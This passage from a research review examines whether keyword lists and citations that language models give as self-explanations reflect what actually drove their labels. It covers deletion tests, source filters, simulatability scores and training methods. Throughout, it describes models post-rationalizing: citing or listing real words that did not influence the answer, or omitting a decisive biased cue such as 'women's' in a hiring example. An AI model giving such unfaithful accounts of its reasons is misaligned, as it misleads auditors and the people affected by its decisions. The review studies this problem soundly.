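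The harmless comments also limit how far the scores could fall. Deleting "repulsive" from "They are repulsive human beings" makes the comment harmless, but deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it offensive. Deleting even perfect keywords would therefore change few labels in the harmless half of the collection.

#### Matching records

Teofili and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT-5, the newest models in any study here, along with the older Llama 3.1 8B. The models decided whether two database records described the same thing, such as whether listings for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 were for the same camera. They also scored how much each word had contributed to the answer. These scores are similar to keyword lists, since a model would presumably list the highest-scoring words.

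Across ten datasets, the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of words, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and recorded the F1 score each time. They summarised the scores as the area under the resulting curve. A small area is good because it means the predictions became inaccurate soon after the supposedly important words were removed.

The comparison included two attribution methods for this kind of task, Lemon and Certa. Lemon works much like LIME. Certa copies values from a third record into one of the two records until the answer changes, and counts how often each value was needed for the change. The table shows the average areas, with a range for the three prompts the researchers tried.

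| Model | Model's own scores | Lemon | Certa | Certa, limited to words the model rated highly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 to 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Both attribution methods beat the models' own scores for every model, by more than chance would explain. The test favors these methods because they choose words by changing the input and observing the answer, and the test grades them in much the same way. But the test does measure which words an answer depended on, and the models' own scores identified those words less well. The study has no random control, so it does not show how much better than chance the models' scores were.

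The last column of the table gives indirect evidence that they were better. Teofili and colleagues collected the words that a model rated highest under three different prompts, kept the most frequent ones, and let Certa search only among those. This search did almost as well as a full one and used far fewer tokens, so the models' highest-rated words must often have included the ones that mattered, even if the order was wrong. The evidence is not conclusive, because the program considered more words whenever the initial selection accounted for too little of the total score.

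The models' scores also depended on the prompt. The researchers compared the rankings from each pair of prompts on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the models scored whole fields, such as a product's model or price, ChatGPT-5 averaged between 0.61 and 0.66 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 0.31 and 0.37. Some of this variation could come from real differences in how the model decides under each prompt. But the scores for fields were also almost unrelated to the scores for the words inside them, even though both are supposed to describe the same kind of decision.

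#### Rewriting the listed words

Tan and colleagues tested whether a model chooses better keywords after seeing a counterfactual, a version of the text with small edits that reverse the label. The method they recommend takes four calls instead of one. The model labels a review, rewrites it to reverse the label, labels the rewritten version, and then compares the two versions and names the most important words in the original.

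To score the keywords, the researchers masked them and asked the model to fill the gaps in a way that reversed the review's sentiment. They counted how often the model gave the new version the opposite label. The table shows the results for three keywords, with 100 reviews from each source.

| Reviews | Average length | LLaMA3-70B, direct request | LLaMA3-70B, with counterfactual | GPT-4o, direct request | GPT-4o, with counterfactual |
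|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 11 words | 96% | 96% | 93% | 93% |
| Short film reviews | 18 words | 91% | 91% | 81% | 83% |
| Long film reviews | 213 words | 65% | 70% | 44% | 46% |

The counterfactual method did better than a direct request in 11 of the 16 comparisons that Tan and colleagues report, and equally well in the other five. The comparisons also cover lists of one, two and five words. The evidence is consistent, but the benefit is modest, since the largest improvement was eight reviews out of 100.

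The test measures whether changing the listed keywords can reverse the label, so high rates do not show that the original label depended on them. In the film example, a model could fill the gaps left by "superb" and "warm" to produce "A Pixar film with a slow plot, a dreadful cast and a cold ending", and would almost certainly label the result negative. The list would pass, although the original label depended far more on "Pixar". Many adjectives would probably pass, and the study did not try random words.

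### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ both in how they test the words and in what they compare them with.

| Study | Models in the test | Test | Comparison on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ChatGPT (2023) | Delete the words or keep only them | LIME, occlusion |
| Madsen and colleagues | Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral | Redact the words until the model cannot answer | Other kinds of self-explanation |
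| Fayyaz and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral | Mask a fixed number of words | Random words, attribution methods, human-chosen words |
| Randl and colleagues | Llama 3, Gemma 1.1 | Mask the text in steps | Attribution methods |
| Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | Compare the list with necessary parts of the text | None |
| Carvalho and colleagues | LLaMa3, Gemma3 | Delete the words | None |
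| Teofili and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 | Remove words in steps | Attribution methods |
| Tan and colleagues | LLaMA3-70B, GPT-4o | Replace the words to reverse the label | Another way of asking for keywords |

How well requested keywords compare with attribution methods depends heavily on the quality of the method. Huang and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's internals, so they had to run LIME and occlusion on rounded confidence figures. Requested keywords did about as well as these weak versions. They usually did worse than the stronger methods, which were gradients from inside open models in Fayyaz and colleagues' study and methods designed for matching records in Teofili and colleagues' study. The early tie is therefore better evidence of the limits of LIME and occlusion on ChatGPT than of the quality of its keywords.

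Results also depend on which texts researchers include. Madsen and colleagues scored only texts that the model had classified correctly. This choice could matter a lot for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because Teofili and colleagues found that, with two of the three prompts, its word scores were much more faithful for correct predictions than for wrong ones, by almost 0.5 in the area under the curve. With the third prompt, which included worked examples, the difference was only 0.09, and there was hardly any difference for the other two models.

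Part of that difference may come from how the researchers measured faithfulness. Removing the words behind a wrong prediction can make the prediction right, which raises the F1 score and counts against the explanation. A test of whether the predicted label changes would avoid this.

Test results also depend on the task. A question about where a character is may depend on two words, and a model that lists both will pass almost any test. Long film reviews contain many words that support the same label, so even three well-chosen keywords may make little difference. In Tan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's success rate with three keywords fell from 93% on reviews of 11 words to 44% on reviews of 213 words. This does not mean that GPT-4o chose worse keywords for the longer reviews.

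Some studies use human judgment as the standard instead. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) compares self-explanations, attribution methods and a random baseline with the words that people marked to explain a decision, which it treats as the ground truth. This measures plausibility, so the results may differ from those of a deletion test.

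### Models without results

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The newest results, for ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are about scores for words in database records. The newest models tested on keyword lists in the strict sense are Gemma3 12B and GPT-4o.

Current models' results are hard to predict. Label collapse should affect them less because they are much better at classification. But they may also use more of the text, as the fine-tuned models did on MedicalBios, in which case masking a few words would change fewer labels even if the keyword list were right. This could explain why GPT-4o's rates were lower than LLaMA3-70B's, although Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker model being easier to sway.

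A basic test of a current model would be inexpensive and would not require access to its gradients. For each of 300 texts, a researcher could ask the model for a keyword list and then have it label the text three times: complete, without the listed words, and without an equal number of random words. This would take 1,200 calls, compared with about 55,000 to run LIME on the same texts with 183 altered copies each, the average Huang and colleagues used.

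## What does a filtered list prove about the model?

A filtered list proves that its words are in the text, but not that they influenced the prediction. Filtering normally has no effect on how well a list does in a deletion test. This follows from the definitions of the tests, not from the studies above, so it holds for any model.

### Why filtering leaves the scores unchanged

Deleting a word from a text that does not contain it changes nothing. Let *x* be the text, *K* the model's list, and *K′* the same list after an exact-match filter. The two lists differ only in words that *x* lacks, so removing either list from *x* leaves the same text, and so does keeping only the listed words:

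- *x* without *K* = *x* without *K′*
- only *K* = only *K′*

The model therefore receives the same altered text in both cases and gives it the same probability *f*. For comprehensiveness, this means:

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *K*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *K′*)

Sufficiency and the flip rate don't change, for the same reason. In the film example, the program removes "superb" and "warm" from the review whether it is given the original list, "superb, warm, heartfelt, brilliant", or the filtered list, "superb, warm", so comprehensiveness is 0.06 for both.

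The model could add a hundred invented adjectives to its list without lowering its score on a deletion test, so a good score is no evidence that the list is free of hallucinated keywords.

Filtering does improve plausibility scores. Fayyaz and colleagues measured agreement with human annotators using an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's words that people also marked with the share of people's words that the model listed. If annotators marked "superb" and "warm" in the film review, the model's four-word list would score 0.67 and the filtered list a perfect 1. An exact-match filter cannot lower this score, because annotators mark only words in the text. A developer who tracks this score would see a large improvement but learn nothing more about what influenced the label.

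Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that deletion tests do not suit self-explanations. If they are right, a good score would be weak evidence of faithfulness, but filtering would still not change the score.

### When the scores do change

If a team reports that a source filter raised comprehensiveness from 0.20 to 0.25, something other than the deletion of absent words must have caused the increase. The cause could be random variation between runs, or the design of the filter or the test.

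#### New words replace the deleted ones

Some systems ask the model for more keywords when the filter leaves too few. If the model replaced "heartfelt" with "Pixar", comprehensiveness would rise sharply, because the label depended heavily on "Pixar". The improvement would come from the extra request, which could have produced "Pixar" without any filter.

#### The score depends on the length of the list

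Suppose a researcher divides comprehensiveness by the number of keywords, to keep models from scoring higher just by listing every word. The film list then scores 0.06 / 4 = 0.015 before filtering and 0.06 / 2 = 0.03 afterwards. The score doubles even though the model received the same texts.

Averaging over several steps can raise or lower a score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) masks a growing number of words, word pairs or longer spans, and averages the changes in the prediction. Suppose someone scored the film list this way, one keyword at a time, and removing "superb" alone lowered the probability by 0.04.

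| Order of the list | Fall after each step | Average before filtering | Average after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb, warm, heartfelt, brilliant | 0.04, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.055 | 0.05 |
| heartfelt, brilliant, superb, warm | 0, 0, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

Filtering out words that are absent from the source text doubles the score when those words come first in the list, but lowers it slightly when they come last, because there they repeat the largest fall.

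#### The filter and the test match words differently

The scores stay the same only if the filter never deletes a keyword that the test would have found. For example, if the review has "superb", a case-sensitive filter would delete "Superb" from the list, but a test that ignores case would have masked the word. A filter might also reject the whole phrase "superb acting", although the test would have split it and masked "superb".

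Loose matching can have the opposite effect. If a filter accepts "heartfelt" because it resembles "warm", and then passes "warm" to the test, the program removes a word the model never listed, so the score partly measures the filter's choice of words.

Insertion tests have the same weakness. Siegel and colleagues count any word that shares a stem with the inserted word as a mention, so "exultant" would count for "exultantly". A whole-word filter would delete "exultant", and the model would then seem not to have mentioned the insertion.

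#### The researcher drops empty lists

Suppose a filter leaves 20 of 100 lists empty. Masking an empty list changes no labels. If masking the other 80 lists flips 20 labels, the flip rate is 20% over all the texts, but 25% over the texts that still have keywords. The lists are the same in both calculations, and the second rate is higher only because it excludes the cases in which the model named nothing from the text.

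#### The filtered list affects the prediction

The argument depends on the model making its prediction before the keywords are filtered. If a system filters the keywords and then gives them to a classifier, as in some hate speech research, the filter changes the classifier's input and may change the label.

### What this means for two published tests

#### Redaction with a built-in filter

The redaction check by Madsen and colleagues already skips listed words that are not in the text, so filtering the list against the text first, with the same matching rule, would not have improved any of the results.

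One of their examples shows that a list can pass the filter and still fail the test. A reviewer complains that a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly is "awful" and "the worst film I have seen in a long time". The large Llama 2 model labelled the review negative and listed "Awful" and "Worst". The model still answered "negative" after the program redacted both words. All six versions of the prompt the researchers tried on this review gave the same two words and the same result.

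The rest of the review also complains that the film seems to take place in America and that Kelly has an Irish accent, so the answer is easy to guess. "Awful" and "worst" may well have influenced the original label, but the model could have given the same label without them.

When Madsen and colleagues asked the same model to do the redacting itself, it blanked out Kelly's surname, "America" and "Irish" but left "awful" and "worst". The two explanations of the same label therefore had no words in common, and both failed the check. A source filter would have accepted both because every word in them came from the review.

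#### Absent words that use up a fixed allowance

Fayyaz and colleagues masked no more words than people had marked, so a hallucinated keyword could count toward that limit without masking anything. If annotators marked two words and the model listed "heartfelt", which was not in the text, and "superb", which was, the program could mask only "superb", while the random control would mask two real words.

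This might partly explain why Mistral did worse than random words on e-SNLI. How much it explains depends on how many words the program actually masked for each method.

Filtering the two-word list would not help, because it would still leave only "superb". The order of the steps matters if the model writes a longer list, such as "heartfelt, superb, warm":

- **Cut to two words, then filter:** the list becomes "heartfelt, superb", and then "superb".
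- **Filter, then cut to two words:** the list becomes "superb, warm".

The second order uses the full allowance, so it can raise the flip rate. It also better shows how the model chooses among words that appear in the source text, but it hides how often the model chose words that don't. A researcher could report both results, or mask only as many random words as the program masked from the model's list.

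### How a list of real words can mislead

#### The words had no influence

A model can support its answer with a real word or passage that it did not use to reach that answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes this problem in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a system retrieves relevant documents, and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations. Suppose a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that confirms it. The citation is correct, but the model may have produced the answer from its training and then found a document to match. The paper calls this post-rationalization. It counts a citation as faithful only if the answer causally depended on the cited document.

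Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily such citations can be changed in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a question and five passages, and told it to end each sentence with one citation. They then copied four words from the model's answer into a passage the sentence had not cited, and asked again.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

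Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of the claims. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it moved for 2.9%. Without the added words, the model would have repeated its original answer, so the additions caused these changes.

A source filter would have accepted the cartoon citation, because the passage exists and, after the change, shares four consecutive words with the answer. The experiment shows that a few matching words can determine which source a model cites while the answer stays the same, and a keyword filter checks for the same kind of match. The experiment doesn't prove that the model ignored the cartoon passage, since the added words name the actor and the model may have drawn on them.

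Teofili and colleagues' study of database records is closer to keyword lists. The models scored words that were already in the records, so a source filter would have deleted little, yet attribution methods were much more faithful than the models' own scores. The researchers warn that self-explanations can highlight features that seem reasonable but did not influence the prediction.

#### The decisive word is missing

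Since a filter can only remove words, a reader has no way to tell from "superb, warm" that "Pixar" is missing.

Such omissions matter most when the missing word would reveal a bias. Madsen and colleagues describe a hiring system that, Amazon found, counted membership of a "women's chess club" against applicants but membership of a "chess club" in their favour. If a language model rejected an applicant because of the word "women's" but listed "biology degree" and "no management experience", both phrases could come straight from the application and sound like legitimate reasons. An auditor who read only the filtered list would miss the discrimination.

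Deleting "women's" and running the model again could reveal it, but the auditor would have to suspect the word in advance or test many words that the model did not list.

#### The label did not depend on the text

A model can also list words from the text to explain a label that it would have given to almost any text. For example, Fayyaz and colleagues gave Llama 2 the contradictory sentences "Two racers race on motorcycles" and "Two people are racing cars". Before further training, the model answered "entailment", as it did for most pairs, even with every word masked.

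If Llama 2 had explained that answer with "racers" and "racing", both words would have passed a source filter. But the real reason for the answer would be the model's general preference for "entailment", which no word in the sentences can express.

The cause of the model's answer may also be in the prompt. Cheah and colleagues, for example, inserted hints about a teacher's opinion. A model that followed such a hint could still list several relevant words from the question. If it listed "teacher" instead, a filter that searched the question but not the hint would delete the one accurate keyword.

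### True reasons that the filter deletes

A model may describe a real influence in words that the text does not contain. Suppose it explains the positive film review with "superb, warm, studio's reputation". Only the last phrase points to the influence of "Pixar", but a source filter deletes it because the review does not mention a reputation.

A deletion test would not reveal this loss. It cannot remove "studio's reputation" from the review, so the list scores 0.06 with or without the phrase. A developer who relied on the score might conclude that the filter had done no harm, even though the filtered list gives the reader less information about the model.

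A different kind of test could detect the loss. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* judges an explanation by whether it makes the model's answers to similar inputs easier to predict. An observer who read "studio's reputation" might expect the label to change if the review named an unknown studio instead of Pixar, but one who read only "superb, warm" would have no reason to. Researchers could give one group the complete lists and another the filtered ones, then compare their predictions.

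Other deleted keywords, such as "brilliant", had no influence on the label, and filtering cannot separate them from those that did. It is safer to keep the deleted words so that a reviewer can treat them as possible descriptions of the text or the model and test the ones that matter.

### Agreement with an outside reference

The language model may have used words other than those in its keyword list, even if another classifier relies on the listed words. People sometimes defend a list by citing this overlap, but it shows only that the words are useful for the task.

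#### A simpler classifier

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's explanations with two simple classifiers whose use of each word is easy to inspect. DeepSeek-R1 labelled film reviews, news articles and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and explained each label. For every text, Patil picked out the words that counted most for and most against a simple classifier's own prediction. A program then counted how many of these words appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation.

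The table shows the average shares for one of the classifiers, using up to five words of each kind.

| Texts | Words for, when DeepSeek-R1 was right | Words for, when it was wrong | Words against, when it was right | Words against, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| News articles | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

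When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more of the words that supported the simple classifier's prediction and fewer of those that opposed it. Patil concludes that explanations are related to useful evidence in the text, but adds that the comparison does not directly measure faithfulness.

The pattern would also appear if DeepSeek-R1 merely wrote a good argument for whatever label it had given. Suppose the simple classifier correctly labels a film review positive, and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels it negative. Any sensible defence of "negative" would mention words such as "slow", whether or not they had influenced DeepSeek-R1. Those words count against the simple classifier's prediction.

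Patil also removed the simple classifier's words from the news articles and had DeepSeek-R1 label the articles again. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.75% with the supporting words removed and 85.37% with randomly chosen words removed instead. Of the 7,458 articles, it labeled 276 correctly only after the random removal and 230 correctly only after the supporting words were removed, a net difference of only 46. Removing the opposing words had a larger effect, raising accuracy to 87.68%.

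Patil takes these results as evidence that the words matter to DeepSeek-R1, and the changed labels do suggest that the words had some influence. But the words that best supported the simple classifier's prediction were far from essential to DeepSeek-R1. The experiment also did not test DeepSeek-R1's explanations, because it removed the simple classifier's words rather than the words in those explanations.

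#### Familiar signs of machine-written text

An explanation can also seem credible because it mentions features that experts associate with a label. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models judge whether a person or a machine wrote each text, and explain why. They then took a sample of 840 judgments by six of the models and used a program to search the explanations for terms linked to eight kinds of evidence, such as coherence, formatting and specific detail.

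Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, mentioned coherence or a related feature in 83.3% of its explanations when it correctly identified a machine-written text, and in 85.6% when it wrongly attributed one to a person. A reader could therefore infer almost nothing about which label Mixtral had given from its mention of coherence.

The models also drew opposite conclusions from the same machine-written text about medical malpractice. DeepSeek-V3 cited its coherence and specific examples as signs of a human author, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited its predictable transitions and uniform tone as signs of a machine. Both explanations could describe the text accurately, but that would not show what decided either label.

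Some features were more informative. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned structure or formatting in 91.4% of cases where it correctly identified machine-written texts, and in 33.3% of cases where it labelled them as human writing. This difference doesn't show that structure influenced the label, because GPT-4o may have produced the label for other reasons and then mentioned a feature that fitted it. Yuan and colleagues caution that a match shows only that the model referred to a feature, and is not direct support for the model's decision.

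A source filter would probably delete "coherence" from a keyword list whether or not the model had relied on coherence, because few texts contain the word.

### The case for filtering

None of this makes source filters useless. They answer a question about the text, and in many settings that question matters a great deal.

Fabricated evidence can cause harm regardless of how the model reached its answer. If a moderation system lists a slur that a user never wrote, a moderator may wrongly accuse the user. If a model adds disturbed sleep to a psychiatric patient's symptoms, the error may end up in the patient's record. An exact-match filter removes words that don't appear in the source text, but a reader still needs the surrounding sentence to know what the remaining words mean.

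Filtering also saves time. Khan and Bhuyan describe citations as the part of an answer that a careful reader checks, and such a reader probably checks quoted keywords too. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 posts a day with five keywords each, and 10% of the keywords are absent from the posts. If reviewers spend 20 seconds searching for each absent keyword, the team loses almost three hours a day. A filter does those searches automatically and can link each remaining keyword to its place in the post.

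The unchanged test scores also support filtering. An exact-match filter that does nothing else cannot worsen a list's comprehensiveness, sufficiency or flip rate. A company can therefore add one without giving up anything these tests measure, as long as it keeps the deleted keywords for anyone who wants to investigate them.

The main risk is that people will trust a filtered list more than they should. Madsen and colleagues warn that convincing but wrong explanations create unsupported confidence in a model. They cite a study in which people found self-explanations very convincing, but how convincing the explanations were was unrelated to how well they helped people predict the model's behaviour. When a keyword like "brilliant" is plainly not in the review, readers can see that the list may be unreliable. Filtering removes that sign, but showing "2 of 4 keywords not found in the text" next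 to the list would preserve it.

Researchers could also test whether absent words are a useful warning about the rest of a list. They could compare lists that contained absent words with lists that did not, and check whether the real words in the first group changed fewer labels, after controlling for the number of real words. If so, a higher share of absent words would be an easily computed sign that the rest of a list deserves less trust.

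### What a filtered list supports

For the filtered list "superb, warm", the position is as follows.

| Claim | Does the filtered list support it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| "Superb" is in the review | Yes, if the filter matches whole words exactly | A link to its position |
| The model named "superb" when asked for its reasons | Yes, if the filter only deletes words | The model's original answer |
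| The reviewer thought the cast was superb | Not by itself, because the text could say "not superb" | The surrounding sentence |
| The model invented no evidence | No, because the filter may have deleted it | The log of deleted keywords |
| "Superb" influenced the label | No | Deletion tests with random controls |
| Nothing outside the list mattered much | No | Tests of words that the model did not list |
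| The label is correct | No | A check by a person, or a known answer |

The heading above the list should therefore be something like "Words from the review that the model gave as reasons". "Words that led to this decision" would imply that the words influenced the decision, which filtering does not test. The difference can have legal consequences, for example when a US lender must tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for its decision. A filtered list can show that "short credit history" appears in the application, but the lender needs other evidence that it was a reason for the rejection.

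## Can models report their own reasons, and can they be trained to?

Filtering doesn't make a keyword list more faithful, so any improvement has to come from the model or from using it differently. How much improvement is possible depends partly on whether a model has any access to its own reasons, and researchers disagree about that.

### The sceptics

Sarkar (2024) takes the most sceptical position in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, arguing that a self-explanation is simply the output of another run of the model. If that run has no information about how the first one reached its answer, it cannot report that process, "accurately or otherwise". Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may change the answer, but the explanation still has no link to the process that produced the answer. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside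 the process they seem to describe, and contrasts them with the results of methods such as LIME and SHAP.

Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, and got the false answer that they were real and available in legal databases. This shows how persuasive a confident answer can be, but the answer was about court cases, not ChatGPT's own reasoning.

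Sarkar still thinks exoplanations can be useful for prompting people to think critically about an answer. A chatbot could reply that it cannot explain its own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against what it wrote. A keyword list could likewise have the heading "Words that could support this label".

When a model lists keywords in the same conversation as its label, it can draw on internal values it computed while reading the review, as well as on the words themselves. Those values may contain information about what determined the label. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model uses that information, because the fact that it writes one token at a time doesn't settle the question.

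Herrewijnen and colleagues are sceptical about the experiments too. Deletion and insertion tests, they argue, rely on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

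In their view, language models violate all three. For example, answers that vary between runs undermine the first. They also warn that a model may recognise and favour test inputs that a language model wrote.

They propose also judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. But they say nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so this standard still requires a way to measure faithfulness. One of their suggestions partly avoids this problem by having an attribution method identify the influential words and the language model only describe them in plain language. A further check would test whether the model had distorted them.

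### Measuring whether explanations help predict behaviour

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* defends self-explanations with a test that doesn't delete anything, but checks whether they help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
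3. A second model predicts how the first will answer the new case, once with only the original answer and once with the explanation as well.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is called normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 30%. A score of 100% means the explanations make every prediction correct, and a negative score means they make predictions less accurate. Dividing by the possible gain lets us compare scores between models that are easy to predict and models that are hard to predict.

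The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Five other models made the predictions. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%, or accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG averaged 42.8% for diabetes cases but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

A perfect score was out of reach because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would score 77.8%, but the actual score was 35.6%.

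For 5% to 15% of the pairs, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. However, misleading explanations were not concentrated on sensitive characteristics. In predictions of people's income, they were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age.

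#### Whose explanation it is matters only a little

An explanation might help simply because it gives sensible reasons for the answer. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
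| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the advantage could come from hidden reasoning that a model wrote before answering, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason this way, also showed an advantage.

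The table also gives some support to Sarkar. Explanations from outside models achieved 88% to 95% of the score without access to the original decision, so most of the benefit doesn't require introspection. Even the remaining advantage could come from a model's ability to describe its general tendencies, such as giving a lot of weight to age, without any record of what it did in a particular case. Such explanations would still be useful for predicting the model, but they would be weaker evidence about why one application failed.

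#### Why keyword lists may do worse

These results are for explanations in full sentences, which can contain much more information than a list of keywords. A sentence can state that a patient's age made heart disease more likely but normal cholesterol made it less likely. The list "age, cholesterol" leaves out the direction of each effect, so an observer has to guess what happens when either one changes.

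The cases were also unusually easy to explain. Each was a short profile with a fixed set of features, and the new case differed in one or two of them. A film review has no fixed set of features, and the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so a list of words may help less in predicting the label of another review.

A source filter could remove even more of the useful information, such as GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures, unless the question contained those words.

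### Training on single influential words

Training may help models write better keyword lists, whether or not they can introspect. It can change the explanation to fit the decision, as when the model adds "Pixar" to its list, or change the decision to fit the explanation, as when "Pixar" stops affecting the label. An auditor investigating an existing classifier needs the first kind of change, but most faithfulness scores don't distinguish between the two.

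Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, aimed for the first. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an open model based on Llama 2. For each training text, they redacted one word at a time to find which redaction most lowered the probability the model gave to its own label. They used that word as the target for a one-word explanation. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate".

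They used the same word to make two other kinds of explanation: a copy of the text with the word blanked out, and a copy with the word replaced by one meant to reverse the label, such as "I love waking up early". They then trained separate models, each on 50,000 examples of one kind, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions so that the models would not forget other skills. The training rewarded only the explanations, not the labels.

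The table shows how often redacting the one word the model gave changed its label. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on correct labels without explanations.

| Model and task | Flip rate before training | Flip rate after training on labels | Flip rate after training on keywords | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training on keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment of tweets | 12.0% | 12.6% | 30.0% | 73.7% | 80.4% |
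| 7B, sentence pairs | 19.9% | 16.1% | 45.7% | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| 7B, news topics | 24.8% | 12.7% | 19.9% | 75.0% | 53.2% |
| 13B, sentiment of tweets | 14.0% | 14.1% | 25.5% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| 13B, sentence pairs | 17.7% | 18.2% | 29.9% | 81.4% | 65.3% |
| 13B, news topics | 18.5% | 9.9% | 28.1% | 81.5% | 59.7% |

Training on keywords raised the flip rate in five of the six rows. Few labels depend on a single word, so a rate of 30% is not as low as it may look. When the researchers redacted the most influential word they had found in each of 1,000 tweets, the 7B model's label changed for only 34.2% of them, and the trained model came close to that rate.

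Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell in four rows, including a drop of more than 20 points for news topics. So the training changed the models' decisions, even though it targeted only their explanations. A less accurate classifier's decisions may also be easier to flip, which could account for some of the improvement. Lower accuracy can't explain the results for tweets, where accuracy rose and the flip rate rose much more. Redacting random words after training would show how much easier each model's decisions had become to flip.

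The researchers left out any list containing a word that was not in the text, because they regarded such lists as failures to follow instructions. The scores therefore don't show whether training reduced hallucinated keywords.

#### Whether the gains transfer

The models trained on one-word answers also gave better explanations of tweets when they could list any number of words. The flip rate rose from 21.6% to 45.1% for the 7B model and from 23.4% to 43.5% for the 13B model. Longer lists flip more labels, but the trained models also did better when the lists were the same length.

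Transfer to new tasks was weaker. Training the 13B model on keywords for tweets raised its flip rate by 7.2 points for sentence pairs and 4.4 points for news topics. Models that had learned to blank out or replace words didn't improve reliably on new tasks.

Training on one kind of explanation often helped with the others. A model trained to name influential words in tweets also got better at blanking out words and at rewriting a tweet to reverse its label. Doi and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a general ability rather than one specific to a single test. They note that its successful keywords included "not" and "hate" for tweets, and "Iraq" and "Google" for news.

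A simpler explanation is that the model learned which words usually matter for a task. A person could guess that "Google" is a clue to a news story's topic without knowing anything about the model. Researchers could test this explanation by training a model on words that influenced a different model. If it improved just as much, the training would have taught it about the task rather than about itself.

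### Rewarding a mention only when it matters

A faithful model should mention the words that affected its answer and leave out those that didn't. Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train both behaviours. In one of their examples, the model reads "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" and is asked about Jordan's motive. If adding "secretly" changes the model's answer from being helpful to taking credit, the model gets a reward of 1 for an explanation that mentions "secretly" and 0 for one that doesn't. If adding the word doesn't change the answer, the rewards are reversed.

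They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about social situations and on sentence pairs. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 explanations, and the training made those with above-average rewards more likely. Since half the insertions changed the original model's answer, a model that always mentioned the inserted word or never did would earn only half the possible reward.

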